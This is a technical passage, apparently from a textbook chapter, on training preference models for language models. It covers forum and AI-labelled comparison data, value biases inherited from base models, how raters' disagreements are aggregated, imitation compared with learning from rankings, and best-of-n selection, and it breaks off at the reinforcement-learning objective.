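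Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit. Each contains two comment threads that are identical except for the last comment, and the thread whose last comment has more upvotes counts as better. The researchers used only forums they considered good. They left out one where people judge each other's conduct because it overlapped with one of their tests. The remaining 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, where editors often undo changes they label "suspected vandalism". The restored text counts as better than the text it replaced.

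After one pass through these pairs, the researchers fine-tuned the models on each of seven target datasets: the Reddit summaries, HellaSwag and five sets of ethical judgements. With only 500 target pairs, pre-training on the mixture clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but it did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, though less. Each of the three sources helped on a variety of targets, even where the source and target had little in common, such as Wikipedia vandalism and the quality of summaries.

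Pre-training usually worked better when the researchers first split each ranked pair into two yes-or-no pairs with the labels "good" and "bad". On average, this raised accuracy by 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and by 2 points after 5,000. The result surprised some of the researchers, since a preference model is supposed to learn a ranking.

The proposed explanation is that a model that has learned exactly how Stack Exchange users rank answers may have to unlearn part of that ranking before it can rank summaries. A model that has learned only a rough division into good and bad has less to unlearn.

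They tested this idea on artificial data where they could control how much the two rankings differed. They put all 676 two-letter combinations, from AA to ZZ, in a random order. Each text was one combination repeated several times. In the target task, the better of two texts was the one whose combination came earlier. They then made four altered versions of the order by swapping randomly chosen combinations 10, 40, 160 or 640 times, and a binary version that labelled the first half of the original order good and the second half bad. They pre-trained a model on each version, then fine-tuned every model on the original order.

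The more scrambled the order in pre-training, the more target pairs the model needed. Past a certain point, pre-training was worse than none. The binary version helped about as much as a moderately scrambled order, so it helped less than a ranking close to the target's and more than one far from it. These results support the explanation, but they don't show how much the ranking on a real forum differs from the one that raters of summaries would give. Splitting each pair also doubles the number of training pairs, which might explain some of the gain on real data.

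Askell and colleagues also tried replacing the worse comment in each Reddit pair with text from a language model. Pre-training on these pairs worked much better for HellaSwag and somewhat better for summaries, while the results on ethics were mixed. They suspect the gains arose because HellaSwag and the summary data also contain a lot of model-written text. That fits Lambert's advice to collect comparisons of the kind of text the preference model will later score.

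### From 8 million pairs to 15 million

Askell and colleagues wanted to use less target data, and they did not study the effect of adding more forum data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *WorldPM*, using models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On the original RewardBench, it scored 84.4% with Stack Exchange data, 77.0% with Reddit data and 69.0% with Quora data. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, although most of the test is unrelated to mathematics.

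They then trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, and measured the comparison loss on other people's test sets during training. The results depended on the kind of test.

Adversarial tests contain answers that look good but have a planted error, miss the point or leave something out. On these tests, the loss followed a power law for models of every size, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same proportion.

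Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one in subjects such as programming, mathematics and science. The smallest model improved on none of these tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The largest model improved on all of them.

Subjective tests measure how well a model predicts which answer a person, or an AI rater used in place of a person, preferred. On these tests, more training data brought no lasting improvement at any model size, and sometimes the loss rose.

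Wang, Lin and colleagues think style explains much of this. Raters often prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type, and forum voters do too, though less strongly. Early in training, the model relied on length more than the voters did. It correctly judged 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, its accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second. The larger, longer-trained models therefore depended less on style, which lowers their scores on a test whose raters reward it.

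To check this, the researchers predicted each test's labels from the preference model's scores together with differences in length and formatting, so that style helped every model equally. After this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the tests labelled by humans, but not on those labelled by GPT-4. The models' choices among 256 sampled answers supported the same conclusion. On Arena Hard, whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, the largest model's choices kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge is not told this, they were best after only 600,000.

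Style can't be the whole explanation. The correction made almost no difference on one of the three subjective tests, which used trained raters and strict quality control, and the loss did not fall there either. Even with the correction, more training data did not help on any of the three, and the researchers leave the reason open. Part of the reason may be that raters disagree with each other and make some choices they would not repeat, which more forum data can't help predict.

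WorldPM is more useful as a starting point for further training. The researchers fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three existing datasets, with and without the forum stage. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent, corrected for style.

| Target data | Recognising correct code | Recognising correct mathematics | Predicting human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs, without forum data | 70.5 | 69.9 | 64.8 |
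| 7,000 pairs, with forum data | 78.8 | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 100,000 pairs, without | 75.0 | 72.8 | 65.1 |
| 100,000 pairs, with | 79.5 | 78.2 | 66.9 |
| 800,000 pairs, without | 82.3 | 79.4 | 68.1 |
| 800,000 pairs, with | 82.4 | 83.0 | 68.9 |

On all three measures, models trained on forum data and 7,000 target pairs did better than models trained on 100,000 target pairs alone. Trained people had labelled the 7,000 pairs and GPT-4 had labelled the 100,000, so the two sets differed in more than size. With 800,000 target pairs, the gains from adding forum data were mostly small, and scores on several other tests fell slightly. This broadly matches Askell and colleagues' earlier finding, from far fewer pairs, that the forum stage helps most when target data are scarce.

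### AI raters

An AI label costs less than a cent, according to Lambert. The earliest well-documented large-scale example of AI labelling is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model applies them. The model first revises its own answers using principles drawn from the list, and developers then train a model to imitate the revised answers.

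Developers then use the principles to produce comparisons. They give a language model a prompt, two answers marked (A) and (B), and one or more principles, and ask it to choose the answer that fits the principles better. For the summaries of the forum post, a principle might read "Choose the summary that tells the reader what the writer needs help with." In the early version, developers ended the text with "The answer is:" and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the token A or the token B. Today the model more often explains its reasoning before it chooses. Both methods produce ordinary labelled pairs, and developers train a preference model on them with the usual loss. Some developers now also give the AI rater a rubric, which is a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

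Some prompts don't need a rater. If a user asks for an answer entirely in lower case, developers can sample one answer with that instruction and one without it, check both with a few lines of code, and label the one in lower case as better.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. The difference matters more as the dataset grows. If people mislabel a fifth of the pairs at random, adding more pairs will average out the mistakes. But if an AI rater consistently picks the longer answer, adding more pairs will only strengthen the preference model's bias towards length. Wang, Zeng and colleagues raise a similar objection to datasets labelled by GPT-4, which is known to favour its own answers and those of models trained to write like it.

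Some early studies, particularly those that tested only chat, found that AI labels could completely replace human ones. According to Lambert's summary, later work found that the best results come from sending difficult pairs to people and the rest to an AI rater. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that correcting for the AI rater's bias gives better results than simply mixing AI and human labels. Frontier companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell how much the comparisons help.

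*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public comparison. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and tried to remove the bad ones. People first checked a small number of pairs by hand. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar hand-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a preference model on the result, found which hand-checked pairs it got wrong, and had more pairs like those labelled. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They then used the preference models from this stage, together with AI raters, to filter the rest automatically, and kept 26 million. Their 8-billion-parameter preference model outperformed every earlier open one on seven benchmarks.

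The researchers repeated the first round in several ways to find out what the people had contributed. Filtering the data with AI raters alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI raters similar hand-checked examples raised the score 0.9 points above plain AI filtering, at little extra cost.

A further experiment suggests that the human advantage comes mostly from checking answers carefully rather than from taste. People who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes, written by a language model, on what a good answer to that prompt should contain. It rose to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants to check facts and run code. An AI rater with the same tools might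 do as well, but the experiment did not include one, and the AI raters of 2025 were weaker than those of 2026.

Liu and colleagues also found that adding more pairs did little good unless they were filtered. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs made the preference model no better than one trained on the small starting set alone. About 290,000 of the filtered pairs, 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. This seems to contradict WorldPM, where unfiltered forum votes kept helping up to 15 million pairs. One likely reason is that the forum votes came from people, whereas the 12 million pairs started without human labels. If AI raters' errors are mostly bias, we would expect the benefit of adding more AI labels to run out sooner.

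### What the base model contributes

Two preference models trained on the same comparisons can still value different things. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open preference models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. This search is exhaustive for one-word answers, so the results don't depend on which answers the researchers sample.

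They then looked up the scores the models gave to words that psychologists have sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Over 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. In another 27 versions, which asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect.

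Both groups of models favoured communion words over agency words, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

The same difference appears in the language models themselves, before any preference training. Among the words in the two groups, Llama gives relatively high probability to the agency words and Gemma to the communion words. The researchers also compared 21 pairs of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of various sizes. In every pair, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

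The ten public models had different training data, so the researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same comparison pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In other runs, the researchers used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. The size of the gap depended much more on the number of pairs than on their source, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

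That is more than twice the size of the Nvidia dataset, and it may be too optimistic. Preference models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma, and after 100,000 pairs they still differed from both of the others. A large gap also remained between two public models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method preserves the model's ability to write text, and it may preserve the model's leanings as well. Askell and colleagues found that adding an imitation loss makes forum data more useful, but that loss also keeps the model close to ordinary language, so it may preserve those leanings too.

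It is less certain how much this matters for full answers. A preference for "freedom" over "love" as a one-word answer may not affect which summary of a rent dispute scores higher. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but they call this finding preliminary. Still, a developer who picks a base model for its benchmark results is also choosing some of its values, and an ordinary budget for human comparisons may not be enough to change them.

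### Whose preferences does one score represent?

Even if every label were careful and sincere, raters would still disagree, and a single score has to combine their preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss combines them by a rule that can be derived.

Suppose a dataset contains every pair from a set of answers equally often. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$. Training stops when the upward and downward pushes on each score cancel, which happens when

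$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\qquad\text{for every answer } i.$$

The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the order of the scores must match the order of the sums on the right. Each sum adds up an answer's vote shares against all the alternatives. This total is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that standard preference learning combines the judgements of disagreeing raters in this way.

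Suppose 100 raters rank three accurate summaries of the post about the unpaid rent. The plain one is answer A, the warm one adds a word of sympathy, and the long one adds both sympathy and unrequested advice. The 55 raters who like brevity rank them plain, warm, long, and the 45 who like warmth rank them warm, long, plain. A summary's score against another is the share of raters who prefer it. The plain summary scores 0.55 against each of the others, for a total of 1.10. The warm one scores 0.45 against the plain one and 1.00 against the long one, for a total of 1.45. The long one scores 0.45 against the plain one and 0 against the warm one, for a total of 0.45.

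The warm summary therefore has the highest score, although a majority prefers the plain one to either alternative. The best-fitting scores are 0.53 for warm, 0 for plain and −0.99 for long, and they misjudge every pair:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain against warm | 55% | 37% |
| Plain against long | 55% | 73% |
| Warm against long | 100% | 82% |

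The winner depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect, and on the long summary, a poor answer that nobody would want the policy to write. If the developers had left the long summary out, the plain one would have scored 0.20 higher than the warm one. One could still defend the warm summary as a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last.

Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 55 who like brevity claimed to find the warm summary worst, its total would fall to 0.90, the long one's would rise to 1.00, and the plain one would win with 1.10. The rule also gives a label the same weight whether the rater slightly prefers one answer or finds the other offensive.

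Replacing the Borda count with another voting rule would not remove every difficulty. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no way of combining individual rankings meets a few basic conditions of fairness. One condition is that the order of two options should not depend on a third, and the Borda count violates it in the case of the summaries. Lambert and others have proposed that developers use social choice theory, the study of such rules, to decide openly whose preferences count and how to combine them.

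Other remedies keep more information about the disagreement. Siththaranjan and his co-authors have the preference model predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that divides raters then gets a wide distribution, and developers can avoid answers that some people would find very bad. Developers can also fit separate scores for different people or groups, so that a user who likes warmth gets warm summaries. This requires enough comparisons from each person or group, and each comparison costs a dollar or more.

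Ghafouri and colleagues warn that none of these methods will help if the raters were answering different questions. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their labels will conflict even if they agree about which summary is more informative and which is more supportive. In that case the developers should rewrite the instructions rather than build a separate model for each rater. Checking whether raters repeat their choices will not reveal the problem, because a rater who always reads the word the same way can be consistent.

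## Does learning to rank answers beat imitating good ones?

Askell and colleagues tested this in 2021 on nine datasets, using language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one copy of a model to imitate the better text in each pair, and another to score the better text above the worse one.

In three of the datasets, quality is a matter of degree. One contains the comparisons of Reddit summaries, which the researchers split into about 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. HellaSwag, the common-sense test, offers several continuations of an event, and the researchers paired the most sensible one with a random alternative. Utilitarianism presents two similar scenarios, and the better one is more pleasant for the person in it.

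The other six datasets have only right and wrong answers. They are a large set of computer programs, Lambada (which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage), and four sets of ethical judgements about everyday morality, duty, justice and character.

Preference modelling did far better than imitation on all three ranked datasets, and the gap tended to widen as the models grew. On the binary datasets, the two methods performed about equally well.

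### Middling examples

The researchers' explanation is that imitation must either discard all but the best examples, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. Summary C, for example, mentions the unpaid rent but forgets the deposit. It is better than B, which leaves out the rent altogether, so an imitation model trained on that pair learns to write text like C. When C is paired with A, the good summary, the imitation model trains only on A and learns nothing about C. The preference model learns from both pairs that C ranks between A and B. A right-or-wrong task has no such middle cases, so every correct example is worth copying.

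The format of the data probably explains part of the result too. In the four binary ethics datasets, the two texts in a pair differ only in their labels. The researchers trained the imitation model only on the response, which here is the label. Suppose each label is a single token, $z$ is the number that the output layer gives it before converting to probabilities, and all other tokens have almost no probability. The imitation loss is then

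$$-\log\frac{e^{z_{\text{right}}}}{e^{z_{\text{right}}}+e^{z_{\text{wrong}}}}=\log\big(1+e^{\,z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{right}}}\big)$$

This is the comparison loss with $z$ in place of the score. Both methods train nearly the same classifier, so we should expect similar results. The Utilitarianism task has no labels to predict, so the imitation model trains on the text of the more pleasant scenarios, and the probability of a text depends on more than how pleasant its events are. The ethics results may therefore reflect this difference in format as well as the difference between ranked and binary tasks.

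### Ranking texts and writing them

Most of these tests measured how well a model ranks texts, not how well it writes them. To rank texts with the imitation model, the researchers used the average log-probability per token, because a sum would favour short texts. If summary A has 40 tokens averaging −2.0 and summary B has 30 tokens averaging −2.2, their sums are −80 and −66. The sum ranks B first only because B is shorter, while the average ranks A first.

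Using an imitation model to rank answers puts it at a disadvantage, because it trains only to predict text, while the preference model trains on exactly the kind of comparison in the test. The imitation model might write good summaries and still be poor at ranking summaries from other sources. Askell and colleagues expected their results to carry over to policies, since a model that cannot learn to recognise good outcomes will probably struggle to learn to produce them. That is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to work poorly with a weak preference model, but it doesn't show that a policy trained by imitation writes badly.

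### Programs that pass their tests

The experiment on programs came closer to measuring output. The researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories, each with tests that ran at least half of its lines. They kept each function's definition and description, discarded its code, and had each of their code models with up to 13 billion parameters write eight versions. They then trained the imitation model on versions that passed the tests, and the preference model on pairs of passing and failing versions. Because models had written every version, the preference model could not succeed just by telling human code from machine code.

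For each function in the test set, they sampled 100 versions and ranked them with either method. They wanted to know how often the top-ranked version would be correct if a developer drew only $k$ of the versions. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the version in place $i$ of the ranking is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $N$ be the total number of versions. Averaged over every possible draw, the accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

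The fraction is the probability that the draw includes version $i$ and no version ranked above it.

The preference model did not improve much on imitation. On some curves, accuracy even fell as $k$ grew, so the model chose worse programs when it had more to choose from. Suppose the model ranks four programs, which from top to bottom are wrong, right, right and wrong. The formula gives an accuracy of 50% for one or two draws, 25% for three and 0% for four. With more draws, the result depends increasingly on the top of the ranking, where a single overrated program can lower accuracy a lot. Askell and colleagues call this a failure of robustness.

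Ranking and imitation also performed about equally on Lambada. The researchers note that imitation is a very strong baseline there because language models learn to predict the next word in pre-training.

### Telling human text from machine text

A developer who has only good examples can still create comparisons by using a model's own text as the bad examples. Askell and colleagues tried this by training models to predict whether a person or a language model had written each token. Ranking answers on Lambada by these predictions worked much worse than ranking them by the language model's own probabilities.

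This happens because a perfect detector ranks tokens by how much the model underuses them, however rare they are. Let $P$ be the probability that a person writes a token and $P_\theta$ the probability that the model does. If half of all tokens come from people, the detector gives the probability $D=P/(P+P_\theta)$ that a person wrote the token, so ranking by $D$ is the same as ranking by $P/P_\theta$. Suppose people use one word with probability 0.20 and the model uses it with probability 0.25, and that the probabilities for another word are 0.002 and 0.001. The detector ranks the second word higher, although people choose the first a hundred times as often. Multiplying the model's probability by $D/(1-D)$ recovers $P$, and this combination did improve on the language model.

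### Policies judged by people

A year earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had compared policies directly by having people judge the summaries the policies wrote. They trained imitation models on roughly 117,000 Reddit posts and the summaries the posters had written. They then trained some of these models further, using reinforcement learning on scores from a preference model.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on scores to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better, at about 65% after a correction for length. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and an imitation model of the same size.

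Labellers also rated each summary's overall quality out of 7. Summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on scores received full marks 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. The imitation model nearly matched the quality of its examples but did not exceed it, as expected if mediocre examples limit imitation.

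The advantage carried over to news articles, which neither kind of policy had trained on. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on scores did almost as well on them as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although the policy's summaries were only about half as long.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether log-probabilities could be used to rank summaries. On pairs written by the policies trained on scores, the preference model matched people's choices 62% of the time, while the imitation models' log-probabilities did no better than chance. Larger imitation models were not reliably better at this. So the imitation models not only wrote worse summaries but also showed the weakness in ranking that Askell and colleagues later measured.

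The comparison still wasn't equal. Collecting the preferences took thousands of hours of labellers' time, while the examples for imitation came free from Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have involved spending a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries for the imitation model, which they considered too expensive. Their result is strong evidence that learning from preferences beats imitating ordinary Reddit users, but it doesn't show that it also beats imitating skilled writers.

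### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that a scorer gave a large benefit on mathematics problems, although the results of Askell and colleagues would suggest little benefit because such problems have right and wrong answers. They introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems with solutions written in ordinary language, and used 7,500 of them for training. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve.

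The researchers first fine-tuned a model on these solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether it reached the correct final answer, and trained another model, the verifier, to predict the label. The verifier differs slightly from a preference model trained on pairs because it estimates the probability that a single solution is correct. For a new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest.

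With the full training set, 6-billion-parameter models using this method slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The researchers estimate that the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Some of this gain comes from having 100 attempts, whereas the fine-tuned models gave one answer each, sampled at temperature zero. But the verifier's ranking clearly helped as well. When the researchers combined it with a vote on the final answer, results were best when they counted only the three to five highest-ranked solutions, so the ranking must have added information beyond how common each answer was. But accuracy fell once they sampled more than about 400 solutions, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier ranks highly. A small verifier with a large solution-writing model also worked much better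 than the reverse, which suggests that the verifier often relied on rough cues rather than checking each step.

### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Askell and colleagues suggest that learning to rank answers beats imitating good ones. Their models had trained on millions of Python files, which may have made imitation much harder to beat than it was for Cobbe and colleagues, who had only thousands of mathematics problems.

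In mathematics, Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier brought no benefit when there were few training problems, and gave a strong boost only once the training set was large enough. They think that with little data, a verifier memorises the correct answers before it learns what correct reasoning looks like. These results don't fit the simplest version of the explanation above, which is that verifiers help only when data are scarce.

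The explanation could still be right if a verifier's advantage grows at first and then shrinks as imitation catches up. Neither study covers enough of the range to show this. They also differ in other ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Askell and colleagues, programs | Cobbe and colleagues, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| What imitation trained on | Model-written programs that passed their tests | Solutions written by people |
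| What the scorer trained on | Pairs of passing and failing programs | 100 labelled samples per problem, about 750,000 in all |
| How imitation produced its answer | Choosing the likeliest of the same samples | Writing one answer |

In the programming experiment, imitation also used the tests, to select its training examples. But in the mathematics experiment, only the verifier learned from the 750,000 labelled solutions. A fairer comparison would have been with a model fine-tuned on the solutions that reached the correct answer. I expect this would narrow the gap, though not necessarily close it.

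### A thousand good examples

The best case for imitation came two years later from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on exactly 1,000 prompts paired with answers, with no preference model and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks.

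People compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RLHF. The figures were 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues infer that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a few examples should be enough. In tests with a smaller model, increasing the training set up to 16-fold did not improve the answers. Filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. A small, good set was enough here, which challenges the argument that imitation suffers when developers keep only their best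 data.

However, by the same figures, people strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of comparisons and Claude in 54%, and developers had trained both systems on feedback. The systems had different base models, so neither these losses nor the win over DaVinci003 isolates the effect of the training method.

Much of LIMA's data also came from a ranking. For the 400 examples from Stack Exchange, the researchers took the highest-rated answers and required a score of at least 10, so forum users had already largely separated good answers from bad. Even in this experiment, the strongest evidence for imitation, the imitation loss was a poor guide to quality. As training went on, the model became worse at predicting held-out text while its answers improved, so the researchers chose the final version by hand, judging answers to 50 development prompts.

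*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) questions whether a good style is enough by comparing a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics model was far more accurate on GSM8K, but GPT-4o more often preferred the LIMA model's answers to the same problems, even though many of them were wrong. LIMA's own results rest on similar judgements by people and GPT-4, so they may overstate how well it solved harder tasks. But a preference model trained on such judgements would learn the same mistake.

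Zhou and colleagues also note that writing such good examples takes a lot of effort, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily lead to a weak answer. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the 10 that had malicious intent.

### Imitation against reinforcement learning, 2025 to 2026

More recent comparisons test whether a model can apply what it has learned when the task changes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) started from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some imitation training. They gave one copy more imitation training and another copy reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

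In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The researchers ran each task with text and with images, and also tested the image versions with cards of a different colour and streets in different cities. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except for the tests with changed direction words, where they are percentages of correct single steps.

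| Change at test time | Before | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Further imitation made the model worse in every case, and reinforcement learning made it better. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means the model kept answering in compass directions regardless of its instructions. The gains under new card values were small and depended on letting the model retry after feedback. Reinforcement learning added 5.99 points with ten attempts per problem, but only 0.48 with one.

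Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed some imitation training first. When they applied it directly to the base model, the answers were too long and disorganised for the program to extract a result and reward it, and no run improved. Reinforcement learning also failed when the model had received too much imitation training, because it could not undo the model's overfitting to the original rule.

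Later work has challenged the general claim in Chu and colleagues' title. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary imitation can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, if the training data are suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that another study stopped training early. It adds that many comparisons measure whether fine-tuning damages a model's existing abilities rather than whether it teaches new ones that generalise. However, *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning consistently beat imitation at translating legal texts. The evidence no longer supports a general rule that imitation only memorises, though imitation on narrow data clearly can do so.

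These results are also weaker evidence about preference models than they might seem. The reward in Chu and colleagues' experiments came from a program that checked the answer, so it had none of the errors of a score learned from human comparisons. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains that imitation trains on experts' answers, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own. Some of the benefit may come from that difference rather than from the scores. For example, Ye and colleagues improved context distillation by training on the model's own answers without any preference scores.

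For tasks like summarisation, where quality is a matter of degree, the evidence still favours learning from comparisons, at least when the available examples vary in quality. It is much less clear which method would work better if developers spent the same money on excellent examples. To find out, they would need to give labellers equal time to write answers and to compare them, train the same base model on each set of data, and have people judge the results.

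## How does a score change what a model produces?

Developers can use a preference model's scores to choose among finished answers, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged, or to train the policy itself. To compare the methods, suppose a policy can write only three summaries of the forum post. Summary A, the good one, has probability 0.1 and scores 2. Summary B, which leaves out the unpaid rent, has probability 0.5 and scores 0. Summary C, which mentions the rent but omits the deposit, has probability 0.4 and scores 1. The policy's average score is 0.6.

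### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest method is filtering, in which a program discards any answer that scores below a threshold and draws another. With a threshold of 0.5, users see C 80% of the time, A 20% of the time and never B, and the program needs two draws on average. The threshold is hard to set because the comparison loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. A threshold that removes only the bad summaries of one post might remove every summary of another.

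Best-of-n avoids this problem by comparing only answers to the same prompt. The policy writes $n$ answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each result. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $n$ samples scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ of them do, so when no two answers have the same score,

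$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

Best-of-2 on the three summaries returns B only if both samples are B, which has probability $0.5^2=0.25$. The probability that both samples are B or C is $0.9^2=0.81$, so best-of-2 returns C with probability 0.56 and A with probability 0.19. With 16 samples, the probability of A rises to 0.81.

How far does this move the policy from where it started? Many papers gave the KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the original policy as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound:

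$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi\big)\le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For best-of-2 the bound is 0.19, and the true value in the example is 0.14. The bound is close to the true value when every answer is very unlikely, as long texts usually are, and $n$ is not too large. In other cases the gap can grow without limit. For example, if a policy has only two equally likely answers, the bound keeps growing as the program draws more samples, but the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2=0.69$.

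The bound grows with the logarithm of $n$, from 1.8 for 16 samples to 5.9 for 1,000, so even a large number of samples moves the policy only moderately. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $n$ samples beats a single sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 67% for two samples and 94% for 16. This win rate is calculated with the same score used to pick the best sample, so people may see a smaller improvement.

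The drawback is extra computation, since every answer a user reads requires $n$ answers and $n$ scores. The user also has to wait until all of them are complete. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), paid workers chatted with a model that usually chose among 16 samples. The workers pointed out that the conversations had become slower, and the researchers raised their pay.

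### Training on the winners

Developers can avoid drawing and scoring several samples every time the model answers by using rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They draw n answers to each prompt in a training set, keep the highest-scoring one, and fine-tune the policy on it with the ordinary imitation loss. If the policy learned to imitate these answers perfectly, a single sample from it would follow the best-of-n distribution.

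They can then repeat the process with the new policy. In the example, a second round of best-of-2 gives the same result as best-of-4, with probabilities of 0.06 for B, 0.59 for C and 0.34 for A. The gains are smaller for a real policy because it copies its training examples imperfectly and has to apply what it learned to new prompts.

This is still imitation learning, with a different source of examples. When both samples in a round of best-of-2 are B, the policy is trained to write B.

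### The objective of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, which is the policy as it was before this stage of training. The goal is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximises

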